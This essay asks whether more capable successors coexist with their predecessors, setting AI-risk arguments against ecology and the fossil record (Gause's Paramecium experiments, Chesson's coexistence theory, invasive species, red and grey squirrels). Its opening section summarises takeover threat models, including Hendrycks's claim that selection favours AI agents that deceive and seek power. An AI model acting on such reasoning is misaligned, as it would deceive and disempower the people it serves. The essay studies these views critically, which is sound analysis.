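# Do more capable successors usually coexist with their predecessors? Evidence from ecology and the fossil record

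## The claim that advanced AI would coexist with people

New forms of life have been appearing for more than three billion years, and nearly all of them have encountered older forms. Some of the older forms survived alongside the newcomers, some survived only in places the newcomers could not use, some merged with them, and some died out. Since at least the 1980s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn on this history to predict what would happen to people if machines surpassed them. Some expect people and machines to coexist, as most species appear to do, while others expect machines to displace people, as people have displaced many animals.

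Both camps borrow terms from biology. A *lineage* is a line of descent, such as a species and its descendants, or a family of AI models built from one another. A *successor* is a later and more capable lineage, and its *predecessor* is the earlier one it meets. *Coexistence* means that both lineages persist in the same region over many generations, each able to recover when it becomes rare. *Displacement* means that one lineage causes another to decline or go extinct, by competing with it, killing its members or changing its habitat.

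### The argument for coexistence

Four AI researchers made the case for coexistence in 2023, in the magazine Noema. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, were answering a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They granted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would arrive, meaning an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task. They still thought extinction very unlikely. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

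1. New forms of life have arrived throughout Earth's history, and the older forms usually remain. (The essay leaves this premise unstated, but any appeal to the general record of life needs it.)
2. Greater intelligence does not settle which species die out. Plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction of animals cleverer than themselves.
3. Species depend on one another in a web with no top or bottom, and natural selection readily produces *mutualism*, a relation in which each party gains from the other.
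4. Most extinctions follow from changes in the environment. When one species does end another, it competes for resources, hunts or over-consumes, or alters the climate or the other's *niche*. A niche is the set of resources and conditions a lineage needs, together with its effect on them.
5. None of these routes is open to AI. People supply its energy, materials and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people control how far its data centres spread.
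6. AI cannot maintain itself without people, and a superintelligence would see this and try to preserve them.
7. Anything that would overturn premises 5 and 6, such as the full automation of mining, shipping and chip-making, would take a long time and give people many chances to step in.

Mutualism between people and AI is therefore much likelier than competition.

The premises about AI describe the economy of 2023, so they can become outdated faster than the premises about biology, which depend on fossils and field studies. Richards and colleagues hedged the AI premises with "for now" and "as it stands". They also wrote that the argument would fail in a fully automated economy, where a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous and kill them. They did not expect such an economy in the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.

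Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has since relied more on biology. In his 2025 book, *What Is Intelligence?*, he gives symbiosis a central part in the history of life, with complexity growing as simple replicators joined into larger ones. He sees people and AI as entering the same kind of partnership. That is friendlier than displacement, but it differs from coexistence, since a partner absorbed into a larger whole may persist for a very long time and lose the ability to live alone.

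Premise 2 is true, but it shows only that intelligence is not necessary for causing extinctions, since a species without intelligence can wipe out more intelligent ones. Intelligence may still help a great deal. Richards and colleagues say they know of no case, apart from those caused by people, in which one species drove a less intelligent one extinct, which suggests that such cases are rare. But humans are also the one species with a very large lead in intelligence over the species around them, and a superintelligence would by definition have a similar lead over people.

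### The argument for displacement

The best-known opposing claim comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he wrote that biological species almost never survive a meeting with a superior competitor. The line reached a much wider public the next year when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in a cover essay for *Wired*. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species", according to *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited* (Common Dreams, 2015).

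As his main example, Moravec claimed that northern mammals wiped out most of the southern marsupials after North and South America joined. But according to The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin*, the supposed competitors "probably never even met".

The mechanism behind the claim does not depend on that example. When rivals draw on the same resources, a small advantage lets one side grow at the other's expense until little of the other is left. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, a panel discussion transcript on organism.earth, a speaker illustrated this with American manufacturers facing Japanese competition in the late 1980s, whose slogan was "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". A firm could survive by changing its methods or moving somewhere the pressure was lower, and species can sometimes do the same.

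Moravec forecast coexistence inside a *refuge*, a place that the stronger party does not reach or use, and displacement outside it. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described Earth as such a refuge, where people keep the vote, tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds as if on a pension. The companies obey because people have written the law into their software. Anyone who wants to become a machine must give up legal standing as a human and leave the planet. In space, where no such rules hold, an entity that falls behind its neighbours is "likely to be eaten". Moravec did not expect the refuge to last. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that people could create "tame" superintelligences to support them "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

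The refuge depended on people being able to program the machines' motives. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, reports that Moravec, now 77, concedes he got this part wrong. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that engineers programmed by hand. Modern neural networks instead learn their abilities from data, and he concludes that people will be unable to constrain them and will have to give way. By his own reasoning, the main reason to expect coexistence on Earth is now weaker.

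Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a Darwinian case for displacement that does not depend on Moravec's robots. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He wrote that natural selection works on anything that varies and competes, and that species that behave selfishly towards other species typically have an advantage over altruistic ones. His argument is closer to a disagreement with premise 3 about circumstances than a flat contradiction of it, because mutualism in nature rarely requires altruism. A bee, for example, visits a flower for the nectar. Selection can favour helping another species for as long as this benefits the helper, and Hendrycks and the Noema essayists differ over whether helping people would continue to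 benefit AI.

The assumption that people will no longer be needed also appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records seven chains from six speakers in which AI becomes a "successor species". The chains start with AI matching people across broad domains. People then no longer contribute anything unique or necessary, AI systems copy themselves and run independently (or count as the next stage of development), and people end up marginal or obsolete. The argument would fail at the second step if people kept a necessary role.

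Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a more modest claim than Moravec's. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he compares people facing superintelligent machines with gorillas facing people. The ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged roughly ten million years ago. Gorillas survive, but both living species are critically endangered, and their future now depends mostly on what people decide. Russell's point concerns control. A predecessor may survive for a long time without any say in whether it continues to, so counting surviving species cannot refute his claim.

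### Three questions inside the word "successor"

Arguments on both sides slide between three different relations, and each has its own body of evidence.

One possible relation between people and advanced AI is that of ancestor to descendant. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes Moravec in 1987 looking forward to machines that would call themselves "our descendants". The matching question in biology is whether an ancestral species survives after a daughter species branches off. A daughter species begins as a population of its ancestor, so the two start with much the same needs, unless distance or a change of habits keeps them apart.

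Another relation is between an older group and a newer rival group, such as marsupial and placental mammals. The two groups share only a distant ancestor, and any competition between them involves many species over millions of years. Fossils are the main evidence, and they are better for dating a decline than for finding its cause.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs could become "like an invasive species". Such a species can arrive within a few years from a place where it evolved among different enemies, and resident species may have no defence against it. Biologists have watched this happen many times, so the evidence is far more direct than the fossil record.

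AI fits none of these three relations well. People build it and train it on human writing, which gives it something like an inheritance, but it receives no genes from them and does not branch off from a human population. Like an introduced species, it is entering an occupied world within decades, but it relies on the existing inhabitants to house and supply it, which an introduced rat does not. A success rate taken from any one of the three relations will therefore apply poorly to AI. The conditions under which predecessors survived are a better guide, particularly where the same condition mattered in all three.

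The related term "AI successionism" refers to a moral view, that machines *ought* to inherit the world. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a larger group, who want the heirs to be transformed versions of human beings. Whether either outcome would be good is a separate question from whether people would survive alongside AI.

### Capability, intelligence and fitness

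"More capable" can mean several things. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. Capability is broader and includes everything a lineage can do to the world, whether or not that takes intelligence. Fitness is success at surviving and leaving descendants in a particular environment. A polar bear has high fitness on sea ice but would have very little in a desert, even though its intelligence and strength would be the same.

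The plants in premise 2 show that intelligence, fitness and capability are distinct. Land plants diversified quickly during the Late Devonian, roughly 375 to 360 million years ago. They had no intelligence, but they were fit, because bare land offered light and room with few rivals. They also had an enormous capability to change the planet's chemistry. In one proposed mechanism, their roots broke up rock and released nutrients, rivers carried the nutrients to the sea, algae bloomed and rotted, and the rotting used up oxygen in the water. Richards and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of all species died out, many of them animals more intelligent than any plant.

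This example supports the claim that intelligence does not decide extinctions, but it is much less reassuring about coexistence. The plants' ordinary growth altered conditions that the fish needed, even though the plants did not compete with the fish for food, hunt them or have any aims. An AI lineage with a large enough effect on land, water or air could in principle harm people in the same way, without hostility or recognisable competition.

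Intelligence can even make a species less likely to survive. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) compares two findings. Bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in nature (Sol and colleagues, 2007), but larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction, because large brains come with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters (Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, 2016). A large brain helps an individual survive a bad season, but the slower breeding that comes with it delays the species' recovery from long periods of hardship. This disadvantage applies to people, who breed slowly even for mammals, but need not apply to software, which, as Richards and colleagues note, can be copied almost instantly.

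### Two traps in counting cases

Someone might try to settle the question by listing old forms of life and checking which still exist. Klotz gives such a list, though to show that lineages can last without general intelligence. Cyanobacteria have existed for some three billion years, nautiloids for about 500 million, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million and crocodilians for about 250 million. Many newer and more intelligent animals have appeared in that time, so the list seems to show that old forms easily survive the arrival of more capable ones.

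But these lineages are famous because they survived. The ammonites, shelled relatives of the nautilus, were abundant for hundreds of millions of years and died out in the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs. Someone who looked only at the nautilus would conclude that ancient shelled cephalopods are very durable, but including the ammonites makes the record one survivor and one loss. Judging a whole group by its surviving members is called *survivorship bias*. A fair count would start with every lineage present when the successor arrived and follow each one forward. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because extinctions caused by people are recent and well documented and so come to mind first as examples of displacement.

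Comparing survival times can also mislead if the units differ. A *clade* is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and it may contain one species or a hundred thousand. Klotz observes that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, but this compares a whole clade with a single species. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with mammals, which also survived the extinction that killed the ammonites, or *Homo sapiens* with one species of horseshoe crab.

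Whether a group survived an event can depend on whether the unit counted is a population, a species or a clade. The end-Cretaceous extinction eliminated about 76 per cent of species, including every dinosaur that was not a bird, but dinosaurs survived as a clade because birds are dinosaurs. Similarly, if an introduced predator removes a native fish from nine lakes out of ten, the species survives despite losing nine populations. In general, the larger the unit, the more often the older party appears to have coexisted with the newer one. The statement that old forms of life usually persist is safest for very large clades such as bacteria or plants, and it is a poor guide to the fate of any one species within them.

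Humans are the only living species of the genus *Homo*, and if they died out, few would be consoled that other primates survived. Moravec's calm about the future depends on counting a larger group than the species. He describes the machines as "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form", so in his view the family continues even if every human being is gone.

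## When competing species coexist and when one excludes the other

Moravec's mechanism, in which a small advantage grows until the weaker rival is gone, usually takes so long in the wild that few people have watched it from start to finish, but in a test tube it takes a few weeks. In the early 1930s the Moscow biologist Georgii Gause grew several species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria, and counted them every day. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause asked whether two species sharing a steady food supply would reach some balance or one would drive out the other completely.

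### Two pairs of *Paramecium*

Gause put twenty *P. aurelia* and twenty *P. caudatum* into each mixed tube, in a salt solution with a fixed dose of bacteria that could not multiply there. He changed the solution and renewed the bacteria daily to keep the food supply constant. Each day he also removed a tenth of the liquid, along with the cells in it, to make his count. Other tubes held only one of the species.

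On the leanest diet, when the species were grown separately, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. Gause compared volumes because *P. caudatum* cells are much larger. In the shared tubes, both species grew for about five days, reaching roughly 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. By then they were together eating all the food he supplied, so one species could grow only by taking food from the other. *P. caudatum* dwindled and disappeared. Ecologists call this *competitive exclusion*, the loss of one competitor because the other uses a shared limiting resource better.

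*P. aurelia* won mainly because it bred faster. Its *intrinsic growth rate* (r), the rate at which a population grows when it is small and uncrowded, was 1.12 per day, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*. But this ranking depended on the food, because the bacteria Gause supplied produced waste that slowed the growth of *P. caudatum*. In later experiments without those bacteria, *P. caudatum* bred faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better, so either species could win, depending on whether growth rate or tolerance mattered more. Which species is the better competitor therefore depends on the setting.

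In the best-known case of coexistence, published in a French monograph in 1935, Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and both persisted. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure summarising the experiments, *P. caudatum* ate mainly floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast. Yeast cells sink, so the two species fed largely in different parts of the tube.

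A division of food may not fully explain this coexistence. *P. bursaria* carries green algae, which experimenters can remove, inside its single cell. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes tests in which *P. bursaria*, with and without its algae, competed with two other bacteria-eaters. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one species excluded the other when the algae were removed. The most likely explanation is that the algae feed their host, which gives *P. bursaria* food that its rivals cannot reach. One competitor's numbers also fluctuated in a way that matched the effects of liquid in which *P. bursaria* had lived, which supports Gause's suspicion that chemicals released into the water played a part.

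### The test of rarity

Gause was checking a prediction. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, working separately, had developed equations for populations that compete, and researchers have since applied such models even to Neanderthals and modern humans. In the notation of Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, they are:

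(1/N₁) dN₁/dt = r₁ (1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

(1/N₂) dN₂/dt = r₂ (1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

The left-hand side is the growth rate per individual, and N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two species. Each α measures how much one individual slows a species' growth. The first subscript is the species whose growth is slowed, and the second is the species slowing it, so α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, and α₁₁ is the effect of one individual of species 1 on its own species.

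When species 2 lives alone, its population grows until α₂₂N₂ = 1, or N₂ = 1/α₂₂. If a few individuals of species 1 then arrive, too few to affect either species' growth, their per-capita growth rate is r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. By the same reasoning, when species 1 is established, species 2 can increase from rarity only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁.

Two competing species coexist if each can increase when it is rare and the other is common. This requires each species to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's, so that whichever becomes common slows down before it can eliminate the rarer one. If only one species can increase when rare, it excludes the other. If neither can, whichever arrived first in large numbers keeps the place, which ecologists call a priority effect.

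Peter Chesson, an American ecologist, restated the two conditions in terms of two quantities. *Niche overlap* (ρ) is how far two lineages limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The *fitness ratio* (κ₁/κ₂) is how much better one competitor does than the other on average, apart from differences in niche. In terms of the coefficients above:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

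κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

The rest is short. Dividing ρ by the fitness ratio gives exactly α₁₂/α₂₂, and multiplying ρ by the fitness ratio gives exactly α₂₁/α₁₁. The test of rarity requires both results to be less than 1. The first requirement means that the fitness ratio must exceed ρ, and the second means that it must be less than 1/ρ. So the two species coexist when

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

### How large an advantage a given overlap allows

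Chesson's condition turns a vague question about how different is different enough into arithmetic.

| Niche overlap (ρ) | Lowest fitness ratio that allows coexistence | Highest fitness ratio that allows coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

With an overlap of 0.8, a competitor that is 30 per cent better excludes its rival. With an overlap of 0.5, it would have to be more than twice as good to do so. The weaker species can survive a tenfold disadvantage only if the overlap is below 0.1. When the overlap is complete, any advantage leads to exclusion.

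Gause's first pair was close to this last case. Both species ate the same bacteria, and on his estimates of how much each ate, the fitness ratio would also have been 1. But his sampling removed a tenth of the individuals each day, which favoured the faster breeder. Chesson's condition leaves out intrinsic growth rates because, in the basic equations, a faster breeder only fills the tube sooner. When individuals are regularly removed, the faster breeder replaces more of the loss. Adding the daily removal and Gause's measured growth rates to the equations gives *P. aurelia* a fitness advantage of only about 4 per cent, which was enough for it to exclude the other species because the two overlapped completely.

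Coexistence in this sense can still leave the weaker species with far fewer individuals than it would have alone. Suppose two species each limit themselves with a strength of 1 (α₁₁ = α₂₂ = 1), species 2 limits species 1 with a strength of 0.4, and species 1 limits species 2 with a strength of 0.9. The overlap is then √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6, and the fitness ratio is √(0.9/0.4) = 1.5, just below the upper limit of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Both species persist, but at the equations' steady state species 1 has about 94 per cent of the numbers it would reach alone, and species 2 has only about 16 per cent. As the fitness ratio approaches the limit, the weaker species' share falls continuously to zero.

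The same arithmetic explains why a growing gap is more dangerous to the weaker competitor than a large but fixed one. Each time the stronger competitor's advantage doubles, the largest overlap the weaker one can survive falls by half. At a very low overlap of 0.05, the weaker one can survive an advantage of up to 20 to 1. A rival that started level and doubled its advantage every year would pass that limit during the fifth year. To survive a competitor that improves without end, a lineage would have to keep giving up the resources they still shared, until it lived entirely on ones the competitor did not use. Those resources would be a refuge as described in the previous section, which is what Moravec's Earth was supposed to be.

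Greater capability raises the fitness ratio only where it helps a lineage compete for something both sides use. A lineage could be vastly more capable than its neighbours without displacing them if it used resources they did not need. When overlap is zero, the upper limit on the fitness ratio for coexistence is infinite, so competition alone could never remove the weaker lineage.

The trade-off also appears in other models of competition. In *A niche for neutrality*, Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007) modelled annual plants, using the ratio of the species' seed outputs as the fitness ratio. They assumed that neighbours of the other species did 55 per cent as much harm as neighbours of the same species. A plant with a seed output of 8.1 could then persist beside one with an output of 11.9, but a plant with an output of 7.2 died out beside one with an output of 12.8.

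### The paradox of the plankton

Two years later, Gause generalized from results like his own in a review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*. He linked the limited number of species in a community to the limited number of niches that different species can use without driving one another out. More varied surroundings would therefore hold more species.

Lake phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift near the surface, seem to contradict the idea that one competing species will exclude the others. A bucket of lake water may contain dozens of species, even though the water is well mixed and they all need light and much the same few nutrients, such as nitrogen and phosphorus. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson named this problem in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961). He suggested that exclusion in a lake rarely has time to finish, because seasonal changes in the water's temperature, light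 and chemistry shift the advantage to another species.

Variation alone does not let competing species coexist. If each species has the advantage at times but one still does best on average over the years, that species eventually excludes the others. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) reviews the mathematics of what else is necessary. The best-known mechanism is the *storage effect*. Species must do well at different times, and each must face the most competition when conditions suit it. Each must also have a way to survive bad periods, such as seeds in the soil, resting cells in lake mud or long-lived adults. A species that has become rare then gains a great deal in its good years, when its rivals are doing badly and leave resources unused, and loses little in its bad years, so on balance it recovers.

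Among annual plants in southern Spain, the ranking of competitors changes with rainfall, which is one part of this mechanism. Pérez-Ramos, Matías and colleagues (2019), in *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions*, grew ten species under normal rainfall and under drought, which they created by sowing 64 days late so that the plants missed 206 millimetres of rain. Field marigold, which grows fast and uses water inefficiently, was a much stronger competitor under normal rainfall, while compact brome, a grass that uses water more efficiently, did better under drought. If wet and dry years alternate, neither species keeps the advantage for long.

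White mustard ranked first in both treatments. It grew fast and took up a lot of nutrients in normal conditions, and it produced smaller, denser leaves and thicker roots in drought. Variation protects weaker species by creating periods when the leading competitor does badly, but a competitor that can adjust to every condition has fewer such periods. The variation that helps plankton species coexist may therefore offer less protection against a very adaptable successor.

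Variation in space, like variation in time, can allow competing species to coexist. Johnson and Williams (2020), in *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, studied sea blush, a small wildflower native to western North America, and corn salad, a Eurasian relative that had reached the region by the 1880s. Both are common in the same meadows on Vancouver Island, but where one is dense the other tends to be scarce. In pots with up to twenty neighbours, the two plants had almost no difference in niche, and sea blush had the higher fitness. Their model, built from these results, predicts that sea blush will exclude corn salad wherever the two grow side by side, though by a smaller margin in dry soil. They suggest that corn salad persists because the meadow is patchy. The native plant is the stronger competitor in this pair, so a species that arrives later is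 not necessarily more capable.

Some species that live together may not be coexisting stably. If two species are almost identical in both niche and fitness, neither has much of an advantage, and their relative numbers drift by chance until one dies out. In a large population this can take an extremely long time. An observer who found both species present year after year could mistake this for stable coexistence, although neither species tends to recover when rare.

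### What the measurements show

Ecologists have measured the terms of Chesson's condition for many pairs of species, mostly by growing them at different densities and fitting a model to the results. Buche, Spaak and colleagues (2022), in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, put 953 such pairs on a common scale. The pairs included phytoplankton, bacteria and yeasts, annual plants and perennial plants.

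The median niche difference was 0.864 in pairs expected to coexist and 0.019 in the rest, while the median fitness differences were similar, at 0.362 and 0.411. Whether a pair was expected to coexist therefore depended much more on whether the two species needed different things than on how unequal they were. The niche differences also clustered near 0 and near 1, with comparatively few pairs in between, in both microbes and plants.

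In the two-species equations, the niche difference is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the overlap, so a niche difference of 0.864 means an overlap of about 0.14. A fitness difference of 0.362 means that the weaker species has about 64 per cent of the stronger one's fitness, which makes the stronger about 1.6 times as fit. With an overlap of 0.14, that ratio could rise to about 7 before the weaker species was lost. A pair with these typical values is well below the limit, which is good evidence for coexistence among ordinary competitors, although a tenfold difference in fitness would still eliminate the weaker species.

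Large mammals seem to have a similar margin. *More niche partitioning than necessary for coexistence* used chemical traces of diet to estimate dietary overlap among plant-eating mammals weighing roughly 40 to 600 kilograms. The animals divided their food more finely than the calculated minimum needed to offset their differences in fitness.

These figures don't apply directly to newcomers, for two reasons. The forecasts in the survey by Buche and colleagues often rest on short experiments, or on comparisons between plots instead of observations over many years. More importantly, most of the species already lived in the same places. Where two species could not coexist, one had often excluded the other long before ecologists studied them, so the sample suffers from the survivorship bias described in the previous section. Buche and colleagues acknowledge this and point to studies of species with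 no shared history, in which fitness differences had more influence on the outcome.

Competing species may be more likely to keep coexisting if they evolve together. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, Barber, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) began with baker's yeast and a sourdough bacterium that coexisted stably. They let both evolve for about 925 generations, keeping some populations together and others apart. The bacteria accumulated dozens of mutations either way. Those that had evolved alongside yeast could still coexist with it, but those that had evolved alone could not, because the fitness of the two species had diverged. Living with yeast had kept the bacteria from adapting in ways that would have endangered the yeast. If this holds more widely, a successor that develops in constant contact with its predecessor is less of a threat to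 it than one that develops in isolation.

### Why overlap and fitness are hard to separate

Song and colleagues argue that niche overlap, which measures how similar the competitors are, and the fitness ratio, which measures how unequal they are, are not independent. Both quantities come from the same four coefficients, so a change in one quantity nearly always changes the other.

In the worked example above, suppose that species 1 becomes slightly more harmful to species 2, so that α₂₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The fitness ratio rises from 1.5 to about 1.66, but the overlap also rises, from 0.6 to about 0.66, which lowers the limit from 1.67 to about 1.51. Species 2 now dies out, and there is no good way to say whether it was outclassed or too similar to species 1. When Song and colleagues replaced the coefficients with an explicit account of what each species eats, they found that the fitness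 ratio and the overlap could move in the same direction or in opposite directions. A change that brings two species closer in fitness can even make coexistence harder.

The inequality remains a correct test for two species at any given moment, but given this criticism, we can't assume that their overlap stays constant as capability grows. An improving competitor might start using resources that the older species never used, which would lower the overlap. It might equally learn to use the older species' last refuge, which would raise it.

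Ecologists also disagree on how to make these measurements, which adds to their uncertainty. Buche and colleagues counted eleven published definitions of niche and fitness differences, and *Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales* reports that there is little guidance on how and why the methods differ. With three or more species, the test of whether each can increase when rare can also fail. Song and colleagues note that even when every species in a community can do so, one successful invasion can set off further extinctions.

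The theory that Barabás and colleagues review assumes that conditions fluctuate only around a steady pattern, which may be its most serious limit for the question of successors. It can show that a species would recover from rarity against its present rival in its present surroundings, but that result soon goes out of date if the rival is changing quickly.

### Introduced competitors and introduced predators

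People have introduced thousands of species to places where other species already lived in similar ways. If competitive exclusion were common outside the laboratory, many native species should have disappeared as a result, but so far few have. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, reviewed the theory and the data and concluded that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction among long-established residents, either worldwide or in most local communities. Habitat loss and interactions between consumers and the species they eat were much greater threats.

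In *Species invasions and extinction* (2008), Dov Sax and Steven Gaines counted about 2,000 native plant species in New Zealand and about as many introduced ones established in the wild. Only three native plant species had died out. Sax and Gaines also reviewed vertebrate extinctions that other researchers had linked to invaders. The New York Times (2008) reported that predators such as foxes, cats and rats accounted for four-fifths of them.

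Later and larger surveys also linked introduced predators to many extinctions. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (2016), by Doherty, Glen and colleagues, found that 30 species of introduced mammalian predator had contributed to 58 per cent of modern extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel that assesses the state of biodiversity, reported that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions of animals and plants, and had been the only cause in 16 per cent. All such counts are hard to interpret because invaders often act alongside other causes, whose effects are hard to separate. Animals that cats helped to wipe out, for example, had often already lost much of their habitat. Most of the losses that IPBES attributed mainly to invaders were on islands, where many species had evolved without such predators and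 had no defence against them.

Sax explains the difference by saying, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor is rarely better everywhere. It loses its advantage on poor soil, in deep shade or at the cold end of its range, and the native species survives there. A predator can follow its prey into any of these places if it can survive there.

Gause had seen something similar when he added *Didinium* to his tubes. This microbe needs to swallow a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours. In a plain tube the predators ate all the *Paramecium* and then starved. When Gause left a layer of sediment at the bottom, which *Paramecium* could enter and *Didinium* could not, the predators often starved first, and the surviving prey multiplied again. In some tubes with sediment, though, all the prey happened to wander out, and the predators ate them.

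Cats and rats are more dangerous to rare prey than *Didinium* was, because they can eat other things. A predator with only one kind of prey runs short of food as that prey becomes scarce, which gives the last survivors a chance, but one that lives mainly on rabbits or rubbish can keep killing a rare bird until none are left. Human hunters who have other food can do the same.

All this supports the view that new competitors usually leave older species alive, but most introduced plants are not overwhelmingly better than the natives around them. They use light, water and soil in much the same way, and the native is sometimes the stronger plant, as in the meadow on Vancouver Island. We can therefore learn a good deal from the record about what follows a modest advantage, but very little about what would follow a hundredfold one.

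### Losses that may still be on the way

New Zealand's native plants have lived alongside most introduced species for less than two centuries, which is less than one lifetime for a tree that lives several hundred years. The low number of extinctions might therefore mean that the native plants can coexist with the introduced species, or that they are dying out slowly. Ecologists use the term *extinction debt* for extinctions that are inevitable but have not yet happened.

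Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine looked for an extinction debt in California in *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013). European grasses have taken over much of the grassland there, and native wildflowers survive mainly in patches of poor soil that the grasses do not tolerate well. When these apparent refuges are small, they occasionally lose their wildflowers to drought or bad luck, and a species lasts only if seeds from other patches restore it. Gilbert and Levine used field measurements to model the whole landscape. The grasses had made the patches smaller, so each produced fewer seeds and lost its flowers more often. They had also filled the ground between patches, so fewer seeds got across. For some species, the model predicted certain extinction, but only after hundreds of years.

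Nobody will be able to check these forecasts for a long time. They weaken the argument from low extinction counts, because the counts would be about the same today with or without an extinction debt. They do not show that most native plants are part of that debt. Better evidence would come from applying the test of rarity in the field, by checking whether native plants that have become scarce still tend to increase, and whether they return to empty patches at least as fast as they disappear from occupied ones.

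A refuge has to be large enough and well enough connected for its population to replace the individuals it loses. A single count of the survivors is not enough to tell whether a refuge meets these conditions.

### Grey and red squirrels

One species can also displace another through both competition and direct harm. In the 1870s, landowners in Britain began releasing grey squirrels from North America. Britain's only native squirrel, the red, lived in the same woods and ate much of the same food. Greys now outnumber reds by roughly ten to one, and reds have disappeared from nearly all of England and Wales.

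Ordinary competition explains part of the decline of red squirrels in Britain. Grey squirrels are heavier, live at higher densities and digest acorns better, which gives them an advantage in oak woods. They also raid the food that reds store for winter. Where greys are common, fewer young reds survive to join the population. Reds have declined in the same way in northern Italy, where people released greys in 1948, even though researchers have not found the disease there that complicates the British case.

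The disease is squirrelpox, a virus that many British greys carry with little or no illness but that kills most reds that catch it, usually within a couple of weeks. Rushton, Lurz and colleagues, in *Disease threats posed by alien species* (2006), found that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster in regions where greys carried the virus than in regions where they did not. Competition alone would probably have displaced the reds from most broadleaved woodland eventually, but the virus made this happen much faster.

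Niche overlap, measured as shared food, would not have predicted the harm that grey squirrels did to red squirrels by passing on a virus. Two species can eat entirely different things and still pass on a disease if they visit the same trees. Greys also didn't need to be better at finding food, breeding or anything else that people would normally call capability, because the harm came from a virus that they had lived with and reds had never encountered.

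Red squirrels persist on some islands and in large conifer forests, where the seeds are small and grey squirrels lose much of their advantage. Several of these refuges depend on people trapping and killing the greys that get in. In parts of Ireland and Scotland, the return of pine martens after a long absence has helped reds recover while greys have declined. Martens eat both species, but they take a heavier toll on greys, which did not evolve alongside them.

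## How often ancestral species survive alongside their descendants

Grey and red squirrels evolved on different continents before people brought them together. A new species and its ancestor begin as one population, so their niche overlap starts near 1, where even a small advantage can lead to exclusion. Moravec calls advanced machines our descendants, which makes the usual fate of ancestral species relevant here.

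When palaeontologists count cases, they usually find that the ancestral species was still alive when its descendant appeared. The strength of this evidence for coexistence depends on how they define a species, how long the two overlapped, and whether they lived in the same place.

### Three ways for a species to begin

*Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* (Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways a new species can arise. In *budding*, a branch separates and becomes a new species while the ancestor survives, so the two overlap in time. In *bifurcation*, the ancestor splits into two new species and ceases to exist, so the new species overlap with each other but not with the ancestor. In *anagenesis*, the whole population changes without branching until biologists give it a new name, so ancestor and descendant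 do not overlap.

Under bifurcation and anagenesis, the ancestor counts as extinct even though its population never died out. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction. It is neither coexistence nor displacement, and the closest parallel in the AI debate is the hope that humanity's successors will be transformed human beings.

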